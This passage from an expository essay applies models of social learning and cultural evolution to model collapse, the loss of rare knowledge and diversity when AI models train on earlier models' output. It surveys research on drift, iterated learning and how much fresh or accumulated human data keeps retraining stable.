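The strategies first met in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together under a range of conditions. The winner of both stages was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, which learned almost entirely by observing. It gave old information less weight than new. If an agent had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, the program estimated its present value as

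w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. For example, suppose that a behaviour paid 10 when the agent last saw it, the average is 2 and p is 5%. After ten rounds the estimate has dropped to 6.8, and it keeps moving towards 2. The program used such estimates to decide when learning something new was worth a round without earnings.

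The success of copying surprised the organisers. More than half of all Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, usually because it saw a behaviour it already knew. Copying was still worthwhile because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, copying an agent that uses the best of five behaviours gives a behaviour worth, on average, about 2.3 times one found by innovating. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from this selection, copying did badly. A version of the winner that could learn only by innovating came last. In direct competition with the original, it established itself only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing each round.

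Rendell concluded that copiers may not need to judge critically when to copy, as long as the people they copy have chosen the best of at least two options. This still requires someone to compare the options, and it also depends on agents showing what they actually use. Copying a person who repeats a rumour doesn't bring the same benefit, because that person hasn't tested it.

Strategies that ranked higher in the tournament tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used the same one. Those that learned only by copying depended on others to discover new behaviours. When no other strategies were present, they could keep payoffs high only because copying errors occasionally produced a new behaviour. Payoffs fell when the organisers removed these errors, even though agents could still choose well among the behaviours they knew.

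### Copying the majority and copying the best

Copying what is common can be sensible when checking is difficult, because many people are less likely to be wrong than one. But it removes rare behaviours whether or not they are useful. Suppose everyone asks three people at random and does what most of them do. A behaviour that 30% of the population uses falls to 22% in the next round, then to 12% and then to 4%. Copying one person at random would leave it at 30% on average.

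Payoff-biased copying, in which people copy whatever scores best, uses some information about the world but also reduces variety. If two equally common behaviours have payoffs of 1 and 0.9, and each spreads in proportion to its payoff, the worse one drops to 11% of the population after 20 rounds and to 0.5% after 50. If the world then changes in its favour, there is hardly anyone left to copy it from. Critical learners can recover from such a loss by exploring, but people who only copy high scorers cannot.

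de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, examine both kinds of copying in a forecasting game. Explorers predict one of two outcomes and are right 52% of the time. Followers ask eleven people and adopt the majority view. If those eleven were all independent explorers, the majority would be right about 55% of the time, so following can be more accurate than exploring even when exploring costs nothing. As more people follow, though, they mostly ask one another. Nearly everyone then reaches the same conclusion, which may be right or wrong, and at equilibrium followers are no more accurate on average than explorers.

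The researchers then let followers track their sources' records and occasionally replace the least accurate one. Followers' accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, because they gradually stopped listening to explorers, the only sources with information of their own. Explorers were slightly more accurate than followers, but because they forecast independently, their scores varied more than those of followers, who were mostly right or wrong together. The source with the worst recent record was therefore often an unlucky explorer.

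### A preference for original opinions

Critical learning is difficult to apply to forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast before the event and afterwards it is too late to change it. De Courson and colleagues instead gave followers a taste for originality by adding a bonus to a source's score when its forecast differed from the average of the follower's other sources. Explorers' forecasts tend to differ in this way, so followers began listening to them again. Too large a bonus made followers less accurate, because they then ignored other followers who had already combined several independent views.

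In the full model, people have a reason to keep exploring because they also benefit from having an audience, such as through fees or prestige. When this benefit was moderate, explorers could coexist with ordinary followers and followers with a taste for originality. Explorers were less accurate than followers but made up for it with a larger audience. About a tenth of the population continued to hold the minority view. Nobody explored if the benefit was too small. If it was too large, the taste for originality died out because followers who had it attracted fewer listeners, and explorers then lost their audience and disappeared as well.

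Agents can cheat by adopting the minority view without finding anything out. When they could do this, the benefit vanished for forecasts that explorers got right only 52% of the time. It returned when explorers were more accurate, because cheats were then wrong often enough to lose followers. Even then, followers sometimes all settled on the wrong answer. Rewarding originality preserves variety, but it raises accuracy only where original opinions tend to be informative.

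### When checking raises the average

A check avoids exploring only when the copy is right, so checking first is better than exploring straight away if c_v is less than a·c. When everyone checks, a is 1 − u, so the limit on c_v is c(1 − u). For c = 0.3, this limit is 0.285 if the answer changes once in 20 generations, but only 0.15 if it changes every other generation. At the faster rate, the limit is stricter than Le's c(1 − c), and a check with c_v equal to half of c is no longer worth doing.

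The check must also bring in information from the world. Asking a second person who copied the same outdated answer doesn't help, since the two will agree. The verifiers that AI developers use to filter training data must meet the same requirement. But a check doesn't have to be perfect. If everyone checks, checking lowers each person's payoff by 0.05, and checks catch only half of all wrong copies, then with the answer changing once in 20 generations, 95% of people still end up right and the average payoff is 0.89. This is because an error that survives one generation's checks may be caught in the next. If checks catch only one wrong copy in ten, the average falls to 0.63, and the population would do better if everyone explored. The two strategies do equally well when checks catch about one wrong copy in seven.

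## What is lost when models copy models in an unchanging world

In Rogers' model, a copied answer becomes wrong only when the world changes, so a population of copiers could keep the right answer indefinitely in an unchanging world. AI models copy less faithfully, because each new model trains on a limited sample of its predecessor's output and learns that sample only approximately. A lineage that trains on its own text therefore loses knowledge, usually rare knowledge first, even when everything in the text remains true.

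### Rare items disappear by chance

Suppose that a model uses a certain word once in every 1,000 words on average and that its successor trains on 1,000 words of its output. The chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a sample of n words is

(1 − p)^n,

which here is 0.999^1000, or 0.37. If the successor gives no probability to words it has never seen, it can't produce the missing word, and neither can any later model in the lineage. The word may also turn up three times by luck, and then the successor uses it three times as often as it should.

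*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that resampling single words in this way is the same process as genetic drift, in which gene variants become more or less common by chance. If a word has frequency μ and the next corpus consists entirely of n newly sampled words, its new frequency has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/n. Resampling is therefore not biased against rare words, but the random errors add up over the generations, and a word whose frequency reaches zero never returns. The word in the example has vanished from about 37% of lineages after one generation, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Where it survives to the tenth generation, it is on average about six times as common as at the start. If half of the old text stays in the corpus each time, the variance added per generation falls to a quarter.

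Averages hide most of this loss. Geneticists measure diversity by heterozygosity, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies it to AI models and uses the standard result that drift reduces it by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation:

H_t = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 1,000, 99% of the diversity remains after ten generations, although most words that began with a frequency of 1/1,000 are gone.

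Phrases are lost more easily than words. If a simple language model predicts each word from the two before it, it has to fall back on one word or none once a rare pair disappears from the corpus, and its continuation becomes more generic. Riis ran such a model for ten generations on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and found that distinctive phrasing was gradually lost this way.

### Why the spread shrinks

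Images don't come from a fixed list of items. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that an image generator can still produce any combination of pixels, so no output is ever completely lost. The paper says theorists usually work with Gaussian distributions (bell curves) for this reason.

Suppose that each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The variance of the new curve is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because that mean always lies closer to the numbers than the true mean does, the estimate is on average slightly too small:

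average new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance.

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 generations keep 0.99^100, or 37%. Heterozygosity declines by the same factor. The median lineage keeps only about 13% of the variance, while a few lineages keep much more by chance and raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the variance averaged over many lineages stays the same. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance of any single lineage still shrinks towards zero, because the errors multiply from one generation to the next. With 100 numbers, the variance typically rises or falls by about 14% per generation, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original variance. The centre of the curve also drifts, so a late model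 produces nearly identical outputs that may lie far from the original data.

### Limited models and imperfect training

Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent its training data, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

A single Gaussian is too simple a model for data that form two separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −3 and +3. About 2% of the data lie in the gap between the curves, within one unit of zero, but a Gaussian fitted to all the data puts 25% there, however large the sample. If later models could copy that Gaussian exactly, this error would be introduced only once. In practice, they also learn from finite samples, so sampling errors add to it.

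Imperfect training can slow the loss as well as speed it up. Gilestro compared trained networks with pure drift. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items missing from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts but also kept producing items that weren't in the original data. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. When it trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, its thirty kinds of output shrank to one within fifteen generations.

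Counting the kinds of output that survive can therefore be misleading, because a network that gives a little probability to everything seems to have lost nothing, even if the proportions are badly wrong. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found a similar problem with images of clothes, shoes and bags. They trained each generator on a mixture of real images and its predecessor's output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had dropped to 57% of its original level. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and had also made the actual bags less typical.

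### The founding experiments

The experiments that made model collapse widely known appeared in 2024 and used models that were small even then. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. Then they gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on what it wrote. They ran each condition five times. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained without any original data, but the models got only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

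"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes early model collapse, in which the model loses rare cases from the tails of the data, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. In the paper's language-model experiment, later generations wrote more and more text that the first model considered very likely, but also some that it would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled the models' perplexity.

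Two features of the experiment's design make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The models generated text with beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations and so favours common wording, much as a low temperature does. This probably sped up the loss. On the other hand, every prompt came from a human article, so some human information reached every generation.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), where MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They compared lineages that trained only on synthetic images, lineages that also kept a fixed set of real images, and lineages that received new real images in every generation. Clear damage appeared within a few generations, and according to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*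 (2024), only new real images prevented it. With too few of them, either the quality or the diversity of the images still declined. Biasing the generators towards high-quality images maintained quality but made diversity fall faster.

### Skill loss and migration

Anthropologists had already asked how a population can lose skills when nothing around it changes. In the model that Joseph Henrich published in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), everyone tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most fall short, but occasionally someone does better than the person they copied. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short, β the spread of the results and N the number of learners. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by

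Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows if the number of learners, N, is above exp(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is below it. When α/β is 5, about 83 learners can maintain the skill. If the skill is harder to copy or results vary less, so that α/β is 7, maintaining it takes about 620 learners. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost many tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute this account.

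Le describes the losses in AI lineages as an example of Henrich's mechanism, but the two are only loosely similar. Henrich's learners choose the best person to copy and sometimes improve on them, which is why a larger population helps. A model trained on a random sample of its predecessor's text doesn't choose the best examples to copy or improve on them.

Drift with migration is a closer match. A small, isolated population loses gene variants by chance, and migrants from a larger one bring them back. For a lineage of models, the migrants are fresh data. Le writes this as a formula for q, the share of items that the lineage still holds. If fresh data supply an item with probability φ, and copying otherwise passes it on with probability σ, then in an unchanging world

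q_{t+1} = φ + (1 − φ)σq_t,

which settles at q* = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ). If σ is below 1 and nobody supplies fresh data, q falls to zero.

### Rare words in small language models

Le tested this account on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The models were word trigrams, which predict each word mainly from the previous two. Each lineage ran for 12 generations, with 30,000 training tokens per generation and five runs per condition. Le counted words outside the 1,000 most frequent as rare, and measured how many of them were still in the training text compared with the first generation.

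To predict the result, Le simulated drift without training any model. The simulation drew words at random in proportion to their frequency in the previous corpus and added the same share of real sentences. It had no parameters to adjust. The results for Darwin were:

| Fresh share of training text | Rare words kept | Drift prediction | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
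| None | 20% | 20% | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 60% | 1.3 times |

Melville's figures were similar, with 18% of rare words remaining when no fresh data was added and 73% remaining with 30% fresh data. The prediction was within three percentage points of the result for both books in every generation.

Copying is useful here. With 30% fresh data, the fresh part contains only 40% of the rare words, and text inherited from earlier generations supplies most of the rest. In Le's formula this corresponds to a σ of about 0.78. No single value of σ fits every row, though, because a word that appears five times in the corpus is less likely to be lost than one that appears once, and fresh data change how often words appear. The drift simulation accounts for this.

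The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because a trigram model draws words roughly in proportion to their frequency, as the simulation does. The fit also concerns only vocabulary. The models lost word order too, which drift on single words doesn't predict. By the twelfth generation, one of them wrote "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept".

Bad luck in sampling explains the loss of rare words less well in neural networks. Le also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to write one character at a time. After six generations, it kept only 4% of rare words, or 41% when 30% of the training data was fresh. Most of the loss came in the first generation, because the model learned imperfectly and misspelled most rare words.

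### Why pretrained weights slow the loss

Le then repeated the experiment of Shumailov and colleagues with OPT-125m, using ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and no human prompts. After ten generations without fresh data, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, so the damage doesn't depend on beam search. But the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, more than the 33% expected from drift.

The first copy lost slightly more than drift predicted, and the lineage lost less than predicted only in later generations. Something must have been putting rare words back, probably the model's original pretraining. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which already contained many words that the lineage's text had lost.

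To check this, Le used abstracts of research papers written after OPT-125m's pretraining, with 30% fresh data. Some lineages restarted from the pretrained weights in each generation, and others continued from the previous generation's weights. Le compared both with models trained only on fresh text. The restarting lineages gave words that are rare in human text about 1.6 times less probability than the comparison models did, and this gap had stopped growing. The lineages that inherited their weights gave these words about 2.3 times less probability, and the gap was still growing. For frequent words, the restarting lineages gave only about 1.2 times less probability than the comparison models.

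Inheriting weights can also help. When Le trained models on invented facts that never changed, again with 30% fresh data, lineages that inherited their weights got 65% right, compared with 19% for those that restarted. The lineages that inherited weights could accumulate facts from each generation. Restarting from pretrained weights protects only what was in the pretraining data, and the invented facts weren't in it.

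### What a chain of learners converges to

Under pure drift, chance determines which items survive. If learners have expectations of their own, the outcome becomes more predictable. Researchers who study the evolution of language use the term "iterated learning" for a chain in which each learner learns from the previous one's output.

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed such a chain for Bayesian learners. Each learner begins with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing data. It sees some data from the previous learner, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance that a learner picks a particular hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

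Suppose that there are two possible grammars, A and B, that all learners have a prior of 70% for A, and that each learner hears one sentence, which fits the speaker's grammar 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner uses A is

- 28% after one generation,
- 65% after five,
- almost exactly 70% after ten.

Once the chain has converged, we can learn a great deal about the learners from its output, but nothing about the first speaker. Giving each generation more data slows the convergence but doesn't change where it ends. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, the chain can exaggerate their prior.

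People show the same tendency. Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had each participant learn the relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Most of these chains drifted towards a rising straight line within a few generations, even if they had started with a quite different relation.

A language model has no explicit prior, but its architecture and pretrained weights make some outputs easier to learn than others. The result for OPT-125m's rare words is consistent with this, since the lineage moved towards outputs that the pretrained weights already favoured.

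### A test on larger models

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, openly available models with about 7 billion weights each. Each of the ten generations wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them to get the next. They ran every condition five times.

Guo and colleagues mainly measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that compositionality develops when a language has to be both easy to learn, which favours simple rules, and useful for communication, which keeps different meanings apart. If a language only has to be easy to learn, it eventually becomes too simple to express much. They therefore predicted that compositionality would first rise and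 then fall, whereas ordinary accounts of model collapse would predict a steady decline.

They added two controls. In one, the lineage started from artificial text whose grammar was already completely regular, so an initial rise couldn't come from clearing up irregularities. In the other, they kept only 70% of the passages, either at random or by quality. A larger model judged quality by how well a reader could answer questions about a passage and summarise it, and by whether the passage was consistent. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

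| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, Mistral followed almost the same course, rising to 0.48 and then falling to 0.34. The two kinds of starting text ended at nearly the same value, as convergence to a shared prior would predict. The rise from ordinary text is also fairly convincing, because scores on a separate test of compositional generalisation rose and fell with it. The regular-text control rose by only 0.02, less than the 0.04 spread among the five runs from ordinary text at generation 10, so it is weak evidence against the explanation that the early rise came from tidying up messy text.

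Guo and colleagues attribute the quality filter's success to communicative pressure, but no model in the experiment communicated with another. The judge was a larger model that hadn't trained on the deteriorating text, so it brought in information from outside the lineage, which could also explain the filter's success.

The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "it was John who left" disappeared early, while plain subject-verb-object sentences lasted. Verbs became more regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, though "went" lasted until the tenth. The number of different words halved, from about 28,400 to 14,200. This is better evidence of narrowing than the fall in the Zipf exponent, which Guo and colleagues also cite. The exponent describes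 how steeply word frequency drops from common to rare words, so a lower one means a flatter distribution.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a chain of learners, each trained on the previous one's output, can settle on a structured set of data instead of degrading. The theory covers only simplified linear networks, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely for language models. If a chain converges to the learners' own biases, the quality of the result depends on how good those biases are.

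### Convergence without any training

The same kind of convergence can happen when no model learns anything. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and kept the weights of both fixed. LLaVA described each picture in at most 50 words, the generator drew a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated 100 times. The researchers ran this loop from 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven temperatures each, for 700 runs in all.

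One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library and finished with a luxurious red room. Many others ended in stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or grand interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". Raising the temperature made successive descriptions differ more but led to much the same themes. The size of the changes levelled off after about 20 cycles. When the researchers tried all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, similar clusters of images appeared. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. In a similar loop, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive images were usually very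 similar from the second cycle on.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, but this number is a weak measure of convergence. The method assigns every description to some group, and a few groups, such as "natural landscapes and animals", are very broad. The pictures are more persuasive evidence. The 50-word limit probably also contributed to the convergence, because a short description leaves out most of a picture and the generator fills in the rest with whatever is typical.

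In iterated learning, each step replaces some of the original content with the models' own expectations, which explains why the starting prompt matters so little after many cycles. But these cycles don't retrain the models. Stable Diffusion XL could still draw the prime minister after the hundredth cycle if someone asked for him, whereas a model trained on the hundredth generation's output may have lost that ability.

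## How much human data keeps repeated training stable

In Le's experiments, a modest share of fresh data preserved most rare words, even though Le discarded what earlier models had written after each round. Developers don't have to do this, since old text is cheap to store, and keeping it can stabilise a lineage about as well as a steady supply of new human text. Researchers have compared four ways of assembling the training data for each generation:

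- replacement, in which a model trains only on its predecessor's output
- a fixed fresh share, in which new human data make up part of each training set and the predecessor's output the rest
- accumulation, in which a model trains on the original human data plus everything that all earlier models produced
- accumulation on a fixed budget, in which developers keep everything but can only afford to train on a sample of it.

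### Adding up the errors

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input numbers by giving each one a weight. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then answers the same T inputs itself, with new noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those answers. Error here means the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true relation. For the first model it is

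E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Under replacement, each model learns its predecessor's weights plus a new random error, so wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The errors are independent, so their average squares add up and the nth model has an error of n · E₁. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved this part.

Under accumulation, the nth model trains on n batches of equal size. The first n − 1 batches alone would give wₙ₋₁ again, and the newest batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Since all batches have the same inputs, the model's weights are the average over the batches, in which the newest counts for 1/n:

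wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², so the error is

Eₙ = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ · π²/6.

The infinite sum equals π²/6, or about 1.64. However long the lineage gets, its error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64%.

A larger synthetic dataset doesn't have this effect by itself. If the nth model trains on n batches that all come from its immediate predecessor, the terms of the sum are 1/n instead of 1/n², so the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

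The same arithmetic applies to a learner that estimates nothing but an average, and in that case it is easy to add the other two regimes. With a fresh share f, for example, each model inherits only 1 − f of its predecessor's error, so the total settles at 1/(1 − (1 − f)²). For large batches, the error as a multiple of the first model's is:

| Training data | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
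|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's output | 10 | 100 | none |
| Predecessor's output, in growing amounts | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| 10% fresh, 90% predecessor's output | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 50% fresh, 50% predecessor's output | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Everything so far, nothing fresh | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Fixed-size random sample of everything so far | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |

A lineage that discards old data would need new human data to make up about 37% of each round's training data to match a lineage that keeps all its data but adds no new human data. By generation 100, the original data make up only 1% of the second lineage's pool, but the rest came from models that still closely matched the original data. A fixed training budget makes the error larger but doesn't make it grow without limit.

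Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the last model is still slightly worse than the first, despite training on 100 times as much data. If all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of the first model's.

These figures are averages over many lineages. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that the contrast also holds for individual lineages, with probability one, in both linear regression and Gaussian fitting.

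### Experiments with accumulated data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They trained each model from scratch, then used it to generate a new dataset as large as the original. Under replacement, the loss on unseen stories rose for every model size, and rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell. When the researchers enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to the size of the accumulated one, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the sum above predicts.

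GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the experiment used no human text. It tests whether a lineage stays close to its starting text, but gives little evidence about how well a lineage would retain the much more varied knowledge in human writing.

Results were less consistent for other kinds of data. A generator of molecular shapes kept roughly the same loss over eight rounds of accumulation. For a generator trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, loss rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The replacement lineage ended up generating almost the same face every time. The accumulating lineage still generated both men and women but seemed to have stopped generating glasses and accessories. So rare features can disappear from a lineage even when its average error rises slowly.

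### Stability with a fixed share of real data

Another way to define stability is to ask whether a lineage returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study models that train on a mixture of real data and their own latest output. They proved that such a lineage is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

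Here λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that training can reach. α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness varies between data points.

If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so less than a third of the training data may be synthetic. If Lε/α is 1, λ must be below 1/4, so less than a fifth may be synthetic. Training can therefore include more synthetic data if the first model is better. The same real data can be used every time.

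The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a lineage that violates it may still be stable. It is also local, so it applies only to models already close to the resting point.

Two papers from 2026 examine diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the first, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), every training set contains a share f of fresh data. Up to constant factors, an error made m generations ago contributes to the current divergence from the real data with weight

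(1 − f)^(2m).

With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations back still has 12% of its original weight, compared with about a millionth with 50%. In a test on ten-dimensional artificial data, the model's output scattered widely after 20 generations with 10% fresh data. With 50% it spread out somewhat but kept its structure, and with 90% it hardly changed. The formula assumes that each generation makes only small errors, and keeping them small may take an enormous amount of data when there are many dimensions. If training adds a new error in every round, the divergence can't fall to zero, however much of the data is fresh.

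Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, found that such a lineage drifts even if training is perfect. Generators stop just before removing the last of the noise, because the calculation becomes unstable there, so every output is slightly blurred. The next model learns from the blurred output and blurs it again. If Sₖ is the real distribution after k rounds of blurring, the lineage converges to

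f · [S₁ + (1 − f)S₂ + (1 − f)²S₃ + …].

The average number of rounds in this mixture is 1/f, or ten with 10% fresh data and two with 50%. Broad features survive, but fine ones, such as two neighbouring peaks, merge. More data wouldn't help, since the blur comes from how the model generates its output. The researchers proved that, if training is otherwise perfect, the damage no longer compounds when each generation stops closer to the end than the one before and the gap shrinks to zero.

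### When real data become a small minority

Developers who crawl the web both accumulate old data and collect some new human text, often without knowing which pages people wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this combination for a learner that estimates the centre and spread of a Gaussian. It treats real and synthetic examples alike. They proved that its estimates converge to the truth exactly when

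Σ fₜ · bₜ/Nₜ₊₁ = ∞,

where fₜ is the fresh share of the batch added in round t, bₜ is the size of that batch and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the whole pool afterwards. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly added real data. With equal batches, bₜ/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/t, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, any constant fresh share is enough. The share may even shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/ln t, but 1/√t is too fast.

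Convergence can be extremely slow, however. If most of each new batch is real, the squared error in the estimated centre falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone. If most of it is synthetic, the error falls in proportion to 1/N^(2f), where f is the fraction of each batch that is real. Halving the error takes twice as much data when all the data is real, 32 times as much when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. In one simulation with 90% synthetic batches, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall.

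The same threshold determines how much a perfect AI-text detector would help. If synthetic examples are a minority of each batch, removing them has limited benefit. If they make up 90 to 95% and the pool holds a million examples, removing them helps about as much as having a thousand times more data. Detectors flag roughly 35% of new web pages, which is below the threshold of one half. But the threshold applies to estimating a Gaussian, and there is no reason to expect the same number for rare facts in text.

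If no real data arrive after the first round, the error stays between one and two times its initial value, close to the result for regression. Turgeman and Tirer cite Kazdan and colleagues (2025) for the same contrast between bounded error under accumulation and unbounded error under replacement. They also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Every mixture that included new real images improved on the first model, but improvement was slower with more synthetic images. When the share of synthetic images was high, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect the simple model and training method were responsible.

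Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, cover a much wider class of models than Gaussians. Each generation adds n synthetic examples to the pool and no real ones, so after T generations the real share is about 1/T. Each new model is chosen to make the whole pool as probable as possible. They prove that, with high probability, the model after T generations is still within a distance of about 1/√n of the truth, as long as n grows at least as fast as a certain power of log T. A lineage could therefore run for a very long time without needing much larger batches.

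The proof assumes that probabilities change smoothly with the model's weights, that all models assign nonzero probability to the same outcomes, and that any change to the weights noticeably changes the output. Barzilai and Shamir consider these conditions mostly realistic for neural networks, at least approximately. The last one is doubtful, because in large networks many combinations of weights usually produce the same output.

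They also constructed models for which accumulation fails. In one example, the first model approximates the real data very well, but the second has a fixed chance of being far off, even though all the original data are still in its training set. In another, collapse eventually happens however large the batches are. Both kinds of model would learn the truth from enough real data, but that doesn't guarantee that a model can safely learn from its own output.

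Accumulation can also fail when earlier models' outputs affect which inputs later models receive. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a common procedure in genetics, in which researchers first pick the most relevant of thousands of variables and then fit a model to those. If earlier models supply the answers used to pick the variables, a relevant gene can be dropped, and no later model can use it. Keeping all old data prevents this only if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the combined data. If the ranking has reversed, adding more data makes the wrong choice more certain.

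### Why one per cent of synthetic data can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They consider a single model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, again in linear regression, and let the dataset grow without limit. The synthetic answers follow a slightly different relation from the real ones. The fitted model ends up between the two, at a distance from the truth proportional to the synthetic share. In the simplest case, therefore, the error never falls below

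(1 − f)² · D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two relations. More data can't reduce this floor unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, and they stress that it occurs with as little as 1% synthetic data.

Under the formula, the floor is only 0.01% of D with 1% synthetic data, and 9% of D with 30%. A developer would notice the floor only once other errors had fallen below it. In the theory, poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more adjustable weights than training examples. Experiments with GPT-2 on children's stories and with small image networks supported the theory.

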